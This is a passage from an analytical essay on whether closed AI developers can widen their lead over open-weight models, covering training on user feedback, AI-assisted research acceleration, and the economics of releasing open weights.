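Lambert considers this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate. He argues that reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a model's improvement, so it helps to have many people using the model for the tasks it should get better at. He says closed developers could "potentially" train online on these users' feedback, which suggests that he is describing an opportunity and doesn't know how far they have taken it.

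Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for the developer to learn from how the model is used. When a company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot learns nothing from the sessions. When the company uses an outside host, the traffic goes to the host instead of Moonshot. According to Cloutier and colleagues, one such host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Moonshot and Z.ai have their own coding products, but they see only the usage that goes through those products.

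The evidence that the loop works is indirect. Lambert finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 did better on their tests. The gap between open and closed models is also wide on FrontierCode 2.0, which grades code by what maintainers would accept. User corrections would be a natural way for models to learn what maintainers and other users prefer.

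Explanations other than training on customers' sessions fit equally well. Cloutier and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience than GPT-5.2 despite doing worse on their tests, and they credit Anthropic's harness for this. A company can improve its harness without training on anyone's sessions. On FrontierCode 2.0, the closed models from Google and xAI did only about as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so keeping a model closed is not enough to put it ahead. A company could settle the question by training two copies of one model, with and without customers' sessions, and comparing them on a private coding test. If any company has done this, it has not published the result.

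### Using models to build the next ones

If a developer's best model also makes its researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and helps them more, so a small lead could grow by itself. Closed developers would benefit most, because they use their strongest models internally before anyone else has them. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's version of the ECI.

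OpenAI has published the most specific figures. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. At Anthropic, according to the interview on Air Street Press, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges. On one task, speeding up code that runs on AI chips, the speedup Claude achieved rose from about 3 times to 52 times in under a year.

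What would OpenAI's percentages mean for the pace of research? If agents do a share a of the work in no time and people do the rest at their usual speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − a)

If a is 23%, research would go 1.3 times as fast, and if a is 46%, it would go 1.85 times as fast. Both speedups are far too high as estimates, because the percentages cover only tasks of one length that staff chose to hand over, people still have to check the results, and experiments take as long to run as before.

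*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. But according to METR's analysis, as reported by 机器之心, the rise in ECI scores did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI may also have changed something else in early 2026, such as the size of its models. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently. If so, learning the same methods would partly make up for open developers' shortage of chips.

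METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes it knows things its rivals don't, but outsiders can't check how valuable that knowledge is.

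None of this has shown up as a longer lag. The success rate of OpenAI's agents doubled between March and October, but in about the same period the lag at release on Raschka's index fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match an early leader of each period. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Closed developers had moved past these fixed targets by then, so the shorter times don't show that open models are closing in on the frontier. But they would be hard to explain if closed models were already pulling away.

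It may be too early to see a growing lead. Models that researchers built with October's agents will mostly come out in 2027. The lag in months also changes slowly. Suppose the closed frontier speeds up by 30%, from 14 ECI points a year to 18.2, while open models stay at 14 and start eight points behind. After a year the gap has grown by about half, to 12.2 points, but the lag has grown only from 6.9 months to 8. That change is smaller than the difference between two ways of measuring the lag, so a growing lead could go unnoticed for a year or more, though the gap in points would show it sooner.

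Open developers can use the same loop with weaker models, as Moonshot did with an early version of Kimi K3. If models of equal strength help every developer equally, an open developer whose models trail by a given number of months gets the same help that many months later. The leader's advantage then depends on how much the help improves in that time.

### Who pays for open weights

Lambert argues that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since it released Claude Code to the general public in May 2025. That money pays for the next round of chips and experiments. Judging by spending on Vercel's gateway, open models bring in much less money for the work they do, and part of it goes to the companies that host them.

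A host that didn't pay to train an open model can charge less for it than the developer that did. Moonshot tries to recover some of this loss through Kimi K3's licence, which requires large hosts to make a separate agreement. Openness also brings a developer users and attention and, according to Lambert, helps it raise money by supporting a story that it is keeping up with the frontier. Hosts also supply their own chips, so a developer that can't serve all its customers, as Moonshot couldn't in July, loses less by letting hosts serve them.

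Lambert expects Chinese open developers to be the first to have trouble raising money, as soon as late 2026, and thinks the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. If the trouble began in December 2026, the effect would appear between March and September 2027. The chip rule would be taking effect at about the same time, so it would be hard to tell which of the two had slowed a release.

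Some companies can afford to release open models because they earn their money elsewhere. Amazon, which released Ergo in December 2026, rents out servers and gets paid when customers run almost any model on them. Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models, sells the chips. Thinking Machines has also opened its Inkling model, although it is a young company without such a large business to support it. Lambert expects American open models to slowly regain users from early 2027, and thinks governments and companies that don't want to depend on a single supplier will find new ways to fund open models. So far the newcomers have given users more choice but haven't reduced the lag, since Ergo was 175 days behind at release.

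Companies can also publish a weaker model and keep their best one closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b took about a thirteenth as much computing power to train as GPT-5. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but kept several of its flagships closed.

Meta's shift away from open weights affected the measured lag more. Meta had published the leading open models until about the start of 2025, but it offered Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 in Epoch's May data, well above the 151.6 of Kimi K2.6, the best open model. The first closed models to score that high were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, open models would have been 112 days behind on 28 May instead of 191.
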